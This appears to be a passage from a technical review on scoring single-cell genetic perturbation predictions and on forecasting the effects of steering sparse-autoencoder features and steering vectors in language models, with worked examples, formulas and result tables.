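Suppose a screen measures three genes. One training perturbation changes them by $(5, 1, 0)$ and another by $(5, 0, 1)$, so the mean baseline predicts $(5, 0.5, 0.5)$ for any new target. A held-out perturbation then changes them by $(5, -1, -1)$. The cosine similarity between forecast and result is

$$\frac{5\cdot 5 - 0.5 - 0.5}{\sqrt{25.5}\,\sqrt{27}} \approx 0.91$$

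The score is high because the first gene responds in the same way to every perturbation. Only the other two genes distinguish this perturbation, and the forecast predicts that both rise when they actually fall. Pearson correlation, the more common score in this field, is even higher. Subtracting each vector's average leaves $(3, -1.5, -1.5)$ and $(4, -2, -2)$, which are proportional, so the correlation is exactly 1.

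*Systema* measures a dataset's systematic variation by averaging the cosines between each perturbation's response and the average response. The three responses above would score 0.97. Real screens score lower, averaging 0.41 over ten datasets. The Adamson data score 0.76, the Norman data 0.50 and the leukaemia screen of Replogle and colleagues 0.32.

Some of this shared response comes from the choice of genes. Adamson and colleagues targeted genes that help the cell fold proteins, while Norman and colleagues chose genes involved in growth and cell division, so many of the perturbations within each study disturb the same process. General stress responses also contribute. In the retinal cell line RPE1, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of control cells. Viñas Torné and colleagues attribute this difference to chromosome damage, which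 many knockdowns cause. RPE1 cells have working p53, a protein that halts division after such damage. The leukaemia cells lack p53, and their perturbed and control populations differed much less.

These are mostly real effects of the knockdowns, and a forecast that includes them is correct to do so. But another part of the shared response can be an artefact of the control cells. The predicted and observed changes both subtract the same control average, so any error in that average appears in both. Suppose that no perturbation has any effect, and that all genes vary independently and by the same amount. With $n_p$ cells per perturbation, $n_0$ control cells and a great many perturbations, the mean baseline's correlation with an observed "response" is still about

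$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n_p}{n_p + n_0}}$$

This is 0.71 with 100 cells in each group and falls to 0.20 with 2,500 control cells. Mejia and colleagues saw the same tendency in real data, where the mean baseline scored better when they kept fewer control cells.

Viñas Torné and colleagues compared the mean with CPA, GEARS and scGPT, holding out a quarter of the perturbations in each dataset. The mean beat all three networks on all ten datasets when scored by the correlation between predicted and observed changes from control. On the 20 genes that changed most, it roughly matched or beat the networks, except on three datasets from one cancer study, where scGPT came first. The networks also scored higher on datasets with more systematic variation, with a correlation across datasets of 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT. Ten datasets are few, but an experiment within the RPE1 data supports the same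 explanation. When the researchers removed perturbed cells until the mix of cell-cycle phases roughly matched that of the controls, scores fell significantly.

The mean is therefore hard to beat on conventional scores, and as of late 2026 neither side disputes this. It does less well in absolute terms. As with CIPHER's score, the square of the cosine gives the share of a response that the mean accounts for at the best possible scale. A cosine of 0.76 corresponds to 58%, but the typical cosine of 0.32 in the leukaemia screen corresponds to only about 10%. Some of the remainder is noise that no method could predict.

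### Which metrics register specific effects

One remedy in *Systema* is to measure changes from the average of the training perturbations instead of from the controls. In the example, the held-out response becomes $(0, -1.5, -1.5)$ and the mean baseline's forecast becomes zero, so it gets no credit. The other is centroid accuracy, which is the fraction of other perturbations whose measured expression is further from a given forecast than the correct perturbation's is.

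The table scores three forecasts of the held-out response $(5, -1, -1)$. It uses cosines because correlations over three genes are too easily perfect.

| Forecast | Cosine, from controls | Squared error | Cosine, from training mean | Centroid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: $(0, 0, 0)$ | undefined | 27 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Training mean: $(5, 0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.91 | 4.5 | undefined | 0 |
| Specific effects right, shared effect halved: $(2.5, -1, -1)$ | 0.97 | 6.25 | 0.65 | 1 |

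Squared error ranks the last forecast below the mean, although only that forecast is right about the two distinctive genes. The new reference is also odd in that it gives the mean no score but gives "no change" a positive one. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a talk responding to these proposals, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) object that it is unclear what a good baseline would be under this reference. They also point out that centroid accuracy depends on how similar a screen's perturbations are to one another. Viñas Torné and colleagues add that correlations from any reference do not measure the size of a response and are unreliable for weak perturbations.

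Still, the new reference works as intended. The average cosine between individual responses and the average response fell from 0.41 to −0.06, and the correlation between the methods' scores and systematic variation fell to 0.21.

A change of reference cannot explain why the mean also does well on squared error, because the reference cancels out when one subtracts the forecast from the result. Noise is a better explanation. Write a perturbation's true response as $m + s$, where $m$ is the shared part and $s$ the specific part. Compare two forecasts of a new measurement whose noise has total variance $V_y$. One forecast is $m$ itself, and the other is the result of repeating the experiment, with independent noise of variance $V_q$. Their expected squared errors are

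$$\|s\|^2 + V_y \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_q + V_y$$

The uninformative forecast scores better whenever the noise in the repeat is larger than the specific effect. *Bias-variance analysis* similarly concludes that a model with no perturbation effect can have a lower squared error than the true model.

In practice, the mean response can have a lower squared error than a real measurement of the same perturbation. Mejia and colleagues split the cells with each perturbation in half and used one half to predict the other, a control they call the technical duplicate. In the data of Replogle and colleagues, with 32 cells in each half, the duplicate had a larger squared error than the mean response. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blended the mean response with an independent measurement of the same perturbation. Squared error was lowest when the measurement had a weight of 0.2, while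 the correlation with the result kept rising as that weight increased. If all the errors were independent, a best weight of 0.2 would mean that the noise was four times as large as the perturbation's specific effect, but shared control cells make the real ratio uncertain.

Squared error correctly penalizes a noisy measurement, which is a poor estimate of each gene's expression. But if a real repeat of the experiment scores worse than a constant forecast on some metric, a model's scoring worse than the constant on that metric is weak evidence that its predictions contain no information about the target.

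Mejia and colleagues therefore weight the genes:

$$\text{WMSE} = \sum_i w_i\,(\mu_i - \hat\mu_i)^2$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the measured expression of gene $i$ after the perturbation and $\hat\mu_i$ is the prediction. The weight $w_i$ depends on how clearly the gene distinguishes this perturbation from all the others. The weights are the absolute values of the genes' t-statistics, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, squared, and then normalized to sum to 1. As a check, correcting only the 25 most distinctive of 8,192 genes in the mean baseline's prediction changed the weighted error significantly more than the ordinary error. The mean can never score above zero on a second metric, a weighted $R^2$. Under the weighted metrics, predicting no change did worst, the mean scored near zero and the technical duplicate did best.

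Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 14 datasets and 13 metrics in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They call a metric well calibrated if it clearly separates positive controls from negative ones, and measure this with a "dynamic range fraction". Squared error and correlations measured from the controls were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based metrics did consistently better. Miller and Mejia are also the joint first authors of the earlier work, so this isn't independent confirmation. But *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports that the choice of metric also reverses the ranking of models that predict responses to unfamiliar drugs.

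Weighting genes by their observed response also has a weakness, because the scorer decides which genes matter after seeing the result. The score only slightly penalizes a model that predicts large changes in genes that do not respond. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze raise a stronger version of this objection against scoring only the most responsive genes, because that leaves out all the negative examples.

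Scores on rank-based metrics depend on the distance measure, as *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025) showed for a popular metric similar to centroid accuracy. In the three-gene example, the forecast $(0.5, -0.1, -0.1)$ is exactly one-tenth of the true response. Its centroid accuracy is 0 under Euclidean distance, because it is closer to both training responses than to the correct one, but would be perfect under cosine distance.

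Some metrics cannot detect specific effects. Huang and colleagues shuffled the gene labels on a response and found that two common distances between distributions did not change. These distances compare only how many changes of each size there are, so a forecast with every change assigned to the wrong gene could score as well as a correct one.

By late 2026, it is clear that some metrics measure specific effects much better than others, but there is no agreed standard, and two papers from that November use different metrics. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses the metrics from *Systema* and compares its model with the mean baseline. *CytoWave* (2026) uses correlations measured from control cells and states that this "isolates perturbation-specific responses", but the three-gene example shows that it does not.

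### Whether any model predicts specific effects

Doubts about scoring predate the 2025 benchmarks. *PerturBench* (2024) criticised other benchmarks for relying on mean squared error and for omitting strong deep-learning baselines. It used rank-based metrics alongside root mean squared error (RMSE) to detect models that make nearly the same prediction for every perturbation. Even with these metrics, simple models could still outperform more complex ones.

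*Systema* reports similar results. When changes were measured from the average perturbation, every method scored poorly on untested single genes, though scGPT scored slightly higher than the others. For pairs, only GEARS and scGPT avoided negative scores when training had included neither gene. When training had included one or both, the matching mean was again among the best methods.

The results for centroid accuracy were similar overall, with average scores barely above the mean baseline's. But scGPT did considerably better on some groups of genes in the leukaemia screen, especially those involved in making proteins and copying DNA. Disrupting any ribosomal gene, for example, has a strong and characteristic effect, so a model can predict the response fairly well if it can identify the new target as ribosomal. Viñas Torné and colleagues suggest that scGPT's pretraining on cell atlases helped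 it do this.

The best evidence for deep networks comes from changing how they are trained as well as how they are scored. Mejia and colleagues trained GEARS on the Norman data once with ordinary squared error and once with weighted squared error. On held-out pairs, the weighted error raised the median weighted $R^2$ from −0.068 to 0.555, close to the technical duplicate's score. The new version also scored higher on an unweighted correlation over the most distinctive genes, which matters because training and testing with the same weights could favour it. Its predictions also varied more between perturbations.

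This shows that GEARS can predict much more than the average response to a pair, but not that it improves on adding the two single-gene effects, because its training data included every single-gene perturbation and the comparison had no additive baseline. On untested genes in the Replogle data, the gain was smaller. GEARS outperformed the mean when the researchers considered only the 5% of perturbations that changed the most genes. *Needles in the Haystack* reports that a similar training signal improved several families of models on independent metrics.

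Miller and colleagues make the broadest claim, reporting that on well-calibrated metrics deep networks beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines, and "in some cases" the additive baseline too. That answers the objection that networks learn nothing about individual targets. The result against the additive baseline, which is the harder test for pairs, is more limited.

Two other models have strong reported results, but from different comparisons. In *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues (2025) trained a network on many experiments at once, including drug treatments as well as changes to genes. It learns separate descriptions of the perturbation, the cellular context and the quantity measured. They scored it by correlation in eight contexts and, in a second comparison, by the correlation between predicted and observed changes from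 control. It beat CPA, GEARS, the no-change baseline and regressions that used gene descriptions from databases or foundation models. The baselines they list do not include the training mean. The model also predicts only new combinations of perturbations, contexts and measurements that each appeared in its training data, so it already has data on the perturbation from other experiments, like the methods that carry known effects to new cell lines.

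*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* scores PerturbedVAE on the Norman pairs by RMSE and $R^2$. In the main comparison, PerturbedVAE had an RMSE of 0.447, compared with 0.489 for a nearest-neighbour method, the best of the three simple baselines. In a separate comparison, its RMSE was 0.449, slightly higher than the additive baseline's 0.442. The $R^2$ scores are less informative, since every method in the main comparison scored between 0.95 and 0.99. This is probably because $R^2$ was calculated on expression levels, which differ far more between genes than between perturbations.

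The most direct late-2026 test of predictions for untested genes comes from Huang and colleagues. They describe each target only by its protein sequence, as encoded by a neural network, and score a model on whether it predicts the right direction of change for the 100 genes that responded most. They then subtract the training mean's score on the same target. In RPE1 cells, kernel ridge regression, a simple nonlinear method, beat the mean by 2.31 percentage points (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18), or about two more genes out of 100 with the right sign. The advantage was only 0.01 points when they trained on a tenth of the 871 training targets, 1.33 points with a quarter, and 2.38 with all of them.

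They detected no advantage in leukaemia cells, and the Norman data were too limited to show whether there was one. Their one neural predictor did not beat the mean on any dataset, but they tried only one configuration, so this is weak evidence about deep networks in general. The RPE1 result does show that specific effects can be partly predicted for genes nobody has perturbed, given enough measured perturbations of other genes.

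None of these scores directly measures usefulness. Viñas Torné and colleagues, like Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, suggest judging models on traits that biologists care about, such as how fast cells multiply. *Systema* includes one such test, which measures how well predicted responses identify knockdowns that make chromosomes unstable. The fine-tuned scGPT was the only method clearly better than chance. Given one knockdown that causes high instability and one that causes little, it would rank them correctly 73% of the time. A laboratory could use such a ranking to decide which knockdowns to test first.

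## Forecasting steering from statistics gathered before any intervention

A similar ranking could help with steering, because a developer who wants to change one behaviour often has several candidate features and would like to start with one that steers consistently and disturbs little else. Duan tested whether statistics computed before any steering can identify such features in GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

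### Measuring how cleanly a feature steers

For each model, Duan took a published SAE and chose 300 of its features, leaving out any that were almost never or almost always active. Each trial added one feature's decoder direction, at strength 1, to the last token of a 48-token passage from Wikipedia. The passages for each feature included 16 in which it was most active, 16 random ones and 16 in which it was weak or inactive.

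Duan computes stability, the average cosine between each context's logit change and the mean change across contexts, using both the signed cosines and their absolute values. Suppose steering changes two logits by $(2, 0)$ in one context and by $(-1, 0)$ in another. The mean change is $(0.5, 0)$, so the cosines are 1 and −1. The signed stability is 0, but the absolute stability is 1 because both effects lie on the same line. Unrelated effects still score above zero because each effect is included in the mean. If $n$ effects have the same size and are all perpendicular to one another, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the mean, which is 0.14 for 48 contexts.

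To measure collateral spread, Duan counted the features that changed in a second SAE one to four layers later. Stronger steering changes more features, so the main version of the measure divides this count by the logit change.

The steering was weak. In the three smaller models, the average KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering was at most 0.007, which is about the same as moving a choice between two tokens from 50:50 to 56:44. The results may not hold for steering strong enough to visibly change the text.

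### Four kinds of predictor

Duan's geometric predictors are the lengths of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and how crowded the feature's neighbourhood is. Crowding is the average absolute cosine between the decoder direction and its $K$ nearest neighbours in the dictionary:

$$\text{crowding} = \frac{|\cos(d_f, n_1)| + \dots + |\cos(d_f, n_K)|}{K}$$

Here $n_1, \dots, n_K$ are the neighbours' decoder directions.

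The activation statistics include how often and how strongly the feature is active. For co-activation, Duan first computes how often each other feature $j$ is active when $f$ is, then rescales these rates to shares $\pi_{f,j}$ that sum to 1. The entropy

$$H_f = -\sum_j \pi_{f,j}\log \pi_{f,j}$$

is high if many features accompany $f$ about equally often and low if a few dominate. With four equally frequent companions it is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

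The direct-logit footprint is the decoder direction multiplied by the model's output weights. It gives the logit change that steering would cause if the outputs of later layers stayed the same. Duan summarises it by its size and how concentrated it is on a few tokens.

Ridge regression combines the predictors. It fits a weighted sum of them to the measured results, with a penalty on large weights:

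$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\ \sum_f \left(y_f - \beta_0 - x_f\cdot\beta\right)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|^2$$

Here $x_f$ lists the predictors for feature $f$, and $y_f$ is the measured side effect. Five-fold cross-validation fits the regression on 240 features and predicts the other 60, repeating until every feature has a prediction. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured ranks. A constant forecast cannot score well, so the shared response that makes the mean a strong baseline in gene experiments gives no advantage here.

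Duan fits new weights for each model, so someone with a new model would have to steer a few hundred features before using the method to choose among the rest.

### How well the predictors rank features

The table shows the rank correlation for each set of predictors, averaged over eight measures of side effects.

| Predictors | GPT-2-small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
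| How often the feature is active | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Activation magnitude | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Co-activation | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.07 | not reported |
| Direct-logit footprint | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Geometry | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Everything except activation magnitude | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The combined predictors beat firing frequency by 0.390, 0.421, 0.193 and 0.451, in the order of the columns. A rank correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks, and Gemma's 0.21 for about 4%. So the forecasts are informative, but they leave most of the differences between features unexplained.

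The Llama figure isn't strictly comparable with the others because its average covers a different set of eight measures, one of which is the size of the logit change. The combined predictors do best on that measure, with a correlation of 0.722, partly for the trivial reason that decoder vectors in Llama's SAE vary in length, so steering at strength 1 pushes harder along some features than others. In the other three SAEs, all decoder vectors have the same length. Decoder length alone has a correlation of 0.727 with the size of the logit change in Llama. Without the logit-change measure, Llama's average gain over firing frequency falls from 0.451 to about 0.41.

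Duan also checked whether the predictors only tracked the strength of each intervention, by removing the part of stability that effect size and natural activation explained. The combined predictors still ranked the remaining absolute stability with correlations of 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.49 in Pythia and 0.29 in Llama, but in Gemma the correlation was only 0.01.

The best predictor varied between models. In GPT-2, it was crowding, which had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of downstream features that moved. In Pythia and Llama, the size of the direct-logit footprint predicted this number best (0.39 and 0.46). In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between the length of the encoder vector and signed stability (0.35). Duan concludes that the general procedure transfers between models but no single explanation does.

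### What co-activation predicts by itself

Co-activation is the predictor closest to the dependence structure, but it did little better than firing frequency in GPT-2 and Gemma. Its correlation with absolute stability was 0.03 in GPT-2, 0.16 in Pythia and −0.07 in Gemma.

Co-activation did better at predicting how widely an effect spreads. One of Duan's measures is the effective number of downstream features that change. Co-activation's correlations with this number were 0.21, 0.28 and 0.20 in the three models, each higher than those of geometry or the direct-logit footprint. In GPT-2 and Pythia, co-activation also predicted it better than the combined predictors did. Features that are active alongside many others thus tend to affect more features when steered, but the tendency is weak.

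For Llama, Duan reports only co-activation's correlations with stability after removing the influence of effect size and natural activation. These were modest, at 0.21 for the signed version and 0.18 for the absolute one, but higher than those for geometry (0.15 and 0.11) or the direct-logit footprint (0.07 and −0.03). In a Llama SAE with four times as many features, co-activation's correlations were 0.28 and 0.27 after Duan removed the influence of effect size.

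Duan's results show that a crude summary of co-activation weakly predicts a crude summary of steering's effects, but not how much the full dependence structure could predict. Duan reduces each feature's co-activation with thousands of others to two or three numbers, which reflect how many features it co-activates with but not which ones. The measured side effects are also summaries. A test like the one Kuznets-Speck and colleagues ran on cells would compare a feature's covariances with every downstream feature to the changes that steering causes in those same features.

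### Choosing features the regression has not seen

As a more practical test, Duan used the regression to rank held-out features by predicted cleanliness, which combines high stability with low collateral spread per unit of effect. Duan then steered the highest- and lowest-ranked features, in two groups of 25 to 32 per model, on new passages. The table shows the results for the main set of predictors in each model.

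| Model | Stability, predicted clean and messy | p | Collateral per unit of effect, predicted clean and messy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 0.000004 | 3.49 and 4.01 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.00000001 | 0.682 and 0.707 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.13 | 0.433 and 0.450 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.28 | 0.209 and 0.281 | 0.0001 |

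The predicted-clean features were significantly better on both measures only in GPT-2, and there the difference in collateral spread isn't significant under the stricter of Duan's two corrections for multiple tests. It also disappears when the steering strength is doubled. In Llama, the reduction in collateral spread was larger, at 26%, and remained significant after correction. But with the larger Llama dictionary, the reduction was 15% and not significant (p = 0.09).

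Comparing the best features with the worst also exaggerates the practical benefit, because a developer without the forecast would pick features at random, not the worst ones. Duan compared the predicted-clean features with random groups too. In GPT-2, the predicted-clean features were more stable (p = 0.004), but their collateral spread was not significantly lower (3.49 versus 3.83, p = 0.08). In Gemma, the collateral spread was almost the same (0.433 versus 0.434), so the forecast helped avoid bad features but did not find unusually good ones.

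### Crowded features are easier to steer

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, studied how strongly one must steer a feature to get a chosen effect. They selected features that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text, and tried strengths from 0.25 to 20. For each feature, they recorded the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts.

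Features in crowded neighbourhoods usually needed less steering strength. In Gemma-2-9B, at layer 20, the correlation between the required strength and a feature's average cosine with its 50 nearest decoder directions was −0.546. In Gemma-2-2B it was −0.288 at layer 20, −0.512 at layer 22 and close to zero at layer 24. In Llama-3.1-8B it was about −0.2. With a 65,000-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B, crowding predicted the required strength slightly better than a trial run at strength 1 did. The correlation was −0.435 for crowding and −0.339 for the change in refusals during the trial run.

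The forecasts are only rankings. Most features in the basic Gemma-2-2B test needed a steering strength of 2, 3 or 5, and a regression on geometry and co-activation explained at most 7% of the variation in required strength in any of the main conditions. A trial intervention during selection also removed features with little effect on the output, so the results apply to features that had already shown some influence.

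Qwen3-8B was an exception. Its crowded features were more likely to need a strength beyond the tested range, and crowding did not predict the required strength for features that could be steered within that range.

Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along a direction with many close neighbours also pushes those neighbours, and that the effects add up if the neighbours also promote refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were on average 3.4 times as aligned with a general refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. However, the researchers computed the refusal direction by averaging the decoder directions of the features they had selected. A feature near the middle of that group would have many close neighbours, and those neighbours would be aligned with the average, so the result doesn't establish that the neighbours caused the refusals.

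The test of co-activation had too little data to learn much from. In Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, 59 of the 75 features were never active on the 99 reference prompts, so their co-activation scores were necessarily zero. Among the remaining 16, co-activation had no significant relationship with the required strength. In Llama, the correlations were about −0.13, weaker than those for crowding.

### Whether crowding has one effect or two

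In Duan's GPT-2 results, steering a more crowded feature tends to cause more collateral movement, while Khan and colleagues find that crowded features need less steering strength. Overlap between feature directions could explain both results. Steering feature $f$ at strength $\alpha$ moves the activation along a neighbouring direction by about $\alpha$ times the cosine between the two directions, so at a fixed strength a crowded feature disturbs its neighbours more. If each feature is steered only as strongly as it needs, the two effects could cancel. For example, suppose a crowded feature has neighbours at a cosine of 0.25 and needs a strength of 2, while an isolated one has neighbours at 0.1 and needs a strength of 5. Steering either feature then moves the activation by about 0.5 along each neighbouring direction.

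Duan's GPT-2 screening gives some evidence against complete cancellation. Features predicted to be messy from their geometry moved 15.1 downstream features on average, compared with 12.1 for those predicted to be clean, and changed the logits slightly more. Dividing by the size of the logit change removes only about a third of the gap. But Duan selected the features using several geometric predictors together, and the overall size of the logit change doesn't measure progress towards a chosen behaviour.

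The two studies also found their clearest results in different models. Crowding alone predicted the number of moved features with a correlation of 0.43 in GPT-2, 0.17 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.05 in Pythia, while Khan and colleagues got their strongest results in Gemma. It remains unclear whether crowded features are better or worse choices for steering. Khan and colleagues propose testing this directly by steering each feature at the lowest strength that achieves the intended effect and measuring everything else that changes, but they have not run the test.

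### Agreement among training examples

Many developers steer with vectors computed from examples instead of with SAE features. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could predict from the examples how well such a vector will work. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. For every training question, they recorded the activation with the answer that matched the behaviour and with the answer that did not. The steering vector was the average difference between the two activations.

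On about a third of test questions, steering made the desired answer less likely. The proportion ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would work well. One was how closely the individual differences agreed with the average in direction. The other was how well the average direction separated the two kinds of answer:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

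Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of matching and non-matching answers along the steering direction, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the corresponding variances. Datasets with higher agreement and larger $d'$ had bigger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

Agreement among the individual differences may be linked to effect size partly because it affects the length of the steering vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which shortens the vector. Braun and colleagues mostly added the average without rescaling it, so they used shorter vectors for datasets with low agreement. A shorter vector would not explain why more questions moved in the wrong direction, because to first order a vector's length does not change the sign of its effect.

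These predictors also have a theoretical advantage over Duan's, because a difference between average activations lies within the span of natural variation, whereas an SAE's decoder direction may not. The predictors describe how a behaviour varies along the direction the edit will use. They still forecast only the intended effect, not the side effects.

The predictors don't identify a uniquely correct vector. Braun and colleagues also computed vectors from seven types of prompt, including some with added instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet performed similarly on average. Braun (2026) attributes poor reliability to behaviours that no single direction represents well, in a longer version of the work titled *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

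### Choosing features by their correlation with success

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) use correlation more directly, to choose which features to steer. They record SAE feature activations while the model generates answers to a set of tasks, then correlate each feature's activation with whether the answer was correct. They steer by adding the decoder directions of the features with the highest correlations. Each feature's steering strength is its average activation on correct answers, so it needs no tuning.

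The method has three versions. The first steers the best-correlated feature in the whole model, and the second steers the best-correlated feature in each layer. The third starts with the same features as the second but keeps only those that improve results on validation questions. The table shows scores for Gemma-2-2B.

| Benchmark | No steering | Single feature | One per layer | Pruned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
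| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| BBQ (social bias, ambiguous questions) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

Correlation can find useful sets of features. But the single most correlated feature had little effect except on BBQ, so a high correlation by itself was a poor guide to how much a feature would help. The pruned version also uses intervention results to correct the initial choice of features. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the large HarmBench gain comes mostly from more refusals, not from better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests.

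On GSM8K, every version lowered the average score. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but features that accompany correct solutions may reflect easy problems or a tidy answer format, in which case amplifying them would not improve the reasoning. This would be the omitted-variable problem.

Cho and colleagues measure side effects as the share of changed answers that got worse. On GSM8K this share was between 0.52 and 0.67, so steering spoiled more answers than it fixed. On MMLU they report 0.20 for the version with one feature per layer, about half the 0.41 for fine-tuning. But the accompanying counts, 264 answers that got worse and 299 that improved, would give 0.47. The claim that steering halves the side effects of fine-tuning is therefore uncertain. The measure also covers only the task the features were chosen for, so it would not detect changes in other behaviours.

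### When a good match has no effect

Besides correlating features with success, researchers judge them by how closely they match a known concept. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether a closer match predicts a feature's causal effect, using a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 inputs into 8 numbers and learns to represent 22 of the inputs well. Bal trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the compressed numbers and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign.

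To test a match, Bal ablated the SAE feature and divided the drop in the corresponding output by the average change in all the others. Across a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one, the cosine similarity of the match had a correlation of 0.657 with the logarithm of this ratio. Closer matches therefore tended to have more specific effects, but with large exceptions. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features had no effect because they were never active when the true feature was present.

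Only one of those 17 inert features passed the standard test for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90, although Bal reports in the abstract that 77% (17 of 22) of the features that passed were inert. When Bal retrained the SAEs with a fully reproducible procedure, 18 features in the degraded SAE passed and 3 of them were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and 2 were inert. Among active matches, the correlation between cosine and specificity was 0.859 in the good SAE and 0.471 in the degraded one. Each figure comes from about 20 features in one training run, but they suggest that a match is a less reliable guide to steering when the SAE is poor.

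The inert features in the good SAE were almost perfect matches, with cosines above 0.999. The toy network had stored two true features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned one feature for the whole line. Because SAE activations cannot be negative, this feature was active for one of the true features and had zero activation for the other. Ablating it therefore could not affect the second true feature, but pushing along the line in the opposite direction changed that feature's output 310 times as much as the average for the others.

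An observation can therefore predict the effect of one kind of intervention but not another. How often a feature is active shows when ablating it will do nothing, but not what steering will do, because steering doesn't require the feature to be active. In these examples, decoder geometry correctly predicted the steering effect but gave no indication that ablation would fail. Bal also tried the method on a GPT-2 SAE with 83 concepts, but only seven passed even a weaker test, with a cosine of 0.5. One of the seven was inert, but the sample is too small to estimate a rate.

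### Active features and influential ones

Larger SAEs provide more features that are active on real text, but a smaller share of them seem to affect the output. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B with between 16,384 and about a million features. The number of features active on at least one input in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number whose estimated influence on the output exceeded a fixed threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427, so the influential share of active features fell from about 2% to 0.6%.

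The extra features may still be relevant, because a larger SAE may split one feature into several, each too weak to pass the threshold even if their total influence is unchanged. The threshold is a convention, set so that 2% of features in the smallest SAE would pass. Sarkar and Deka estimate influence from gradients. Their estimates agreed well with the effects of replacing activations with those from another input (a correlation of 0.84 over 1,000 features), but poorly with the effects of setting features to zero (0.36).

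The counts also don't show whether more frequently active features are individually more influential. Duan's frequency baseline is more relevant here, and its correlations with side effects averaged only 0.01 to 0.07.

### Effects that change with the context

Even an influential feature may not have a single effect to forecast. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated individual features, each in many contexts where it was active, and compared the resulting logit changes. They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Few features had effects in a consistent direction.

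Hoang and colleagues explain much of the variation by distinguishing two roles that features play. Some features, which they call value-like, carry fixed information, such as the country a city is in. Others, which they call pointer-like, support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. A feature that helps with copying should raise the logit of "enlarged" in one prompt and "return" in another. With ten prompts and ten different words, each effect could be large and still have a cosine of only about 0.32 with the average effect.

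The effects of value-like features more often fell within a few directions, though usually more than one, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. The comparison is uneven because the researchers found thousands of value-like features but only 4 to 78 pointer-like features for each task and SAE. They also selected the value-like features by intervening on the model and the pointer-like features by their activity on correct answers, so the selection methods may explain some of the difference.

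Duan's measurements at the same layer of the same model agree with the general finding. On new passages, the signed stability of Gemma's features averaged between 0.07 and 0.10 in every group, compared with the 0.06 that perpendicular effects of equal size would score with 256 passages. One could in principle predict that such a feature will steer inconsistently, but predicting what it will do requires information about the particular prompt, which none of these statistics contain.

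## Gradient predictions compared with observational scores

In a language model, the gradient supplies this missing information because researchers compute it separately for each prompt. Attribution patching, which Guo and colleagues trace to 2023 work by Neel Nanda, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of an edit without making it.

The researcher chooses an output to forecast, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and runs the prompt as usual. One backward pass then gives a gradient $g_\tau$ at each token position $\tau$ of the chosen layer. The planned edit is also a vector $\Delta_\tau$ at each position. For steering it is $\alpha d_f$, and for zero-ablation it is $-z_{f,\tau}\,d_f$. The forecast adds up the dot products:

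$$\Delta F \approx \sum_\tau \Delta_\tau\cdot g_\tau$$

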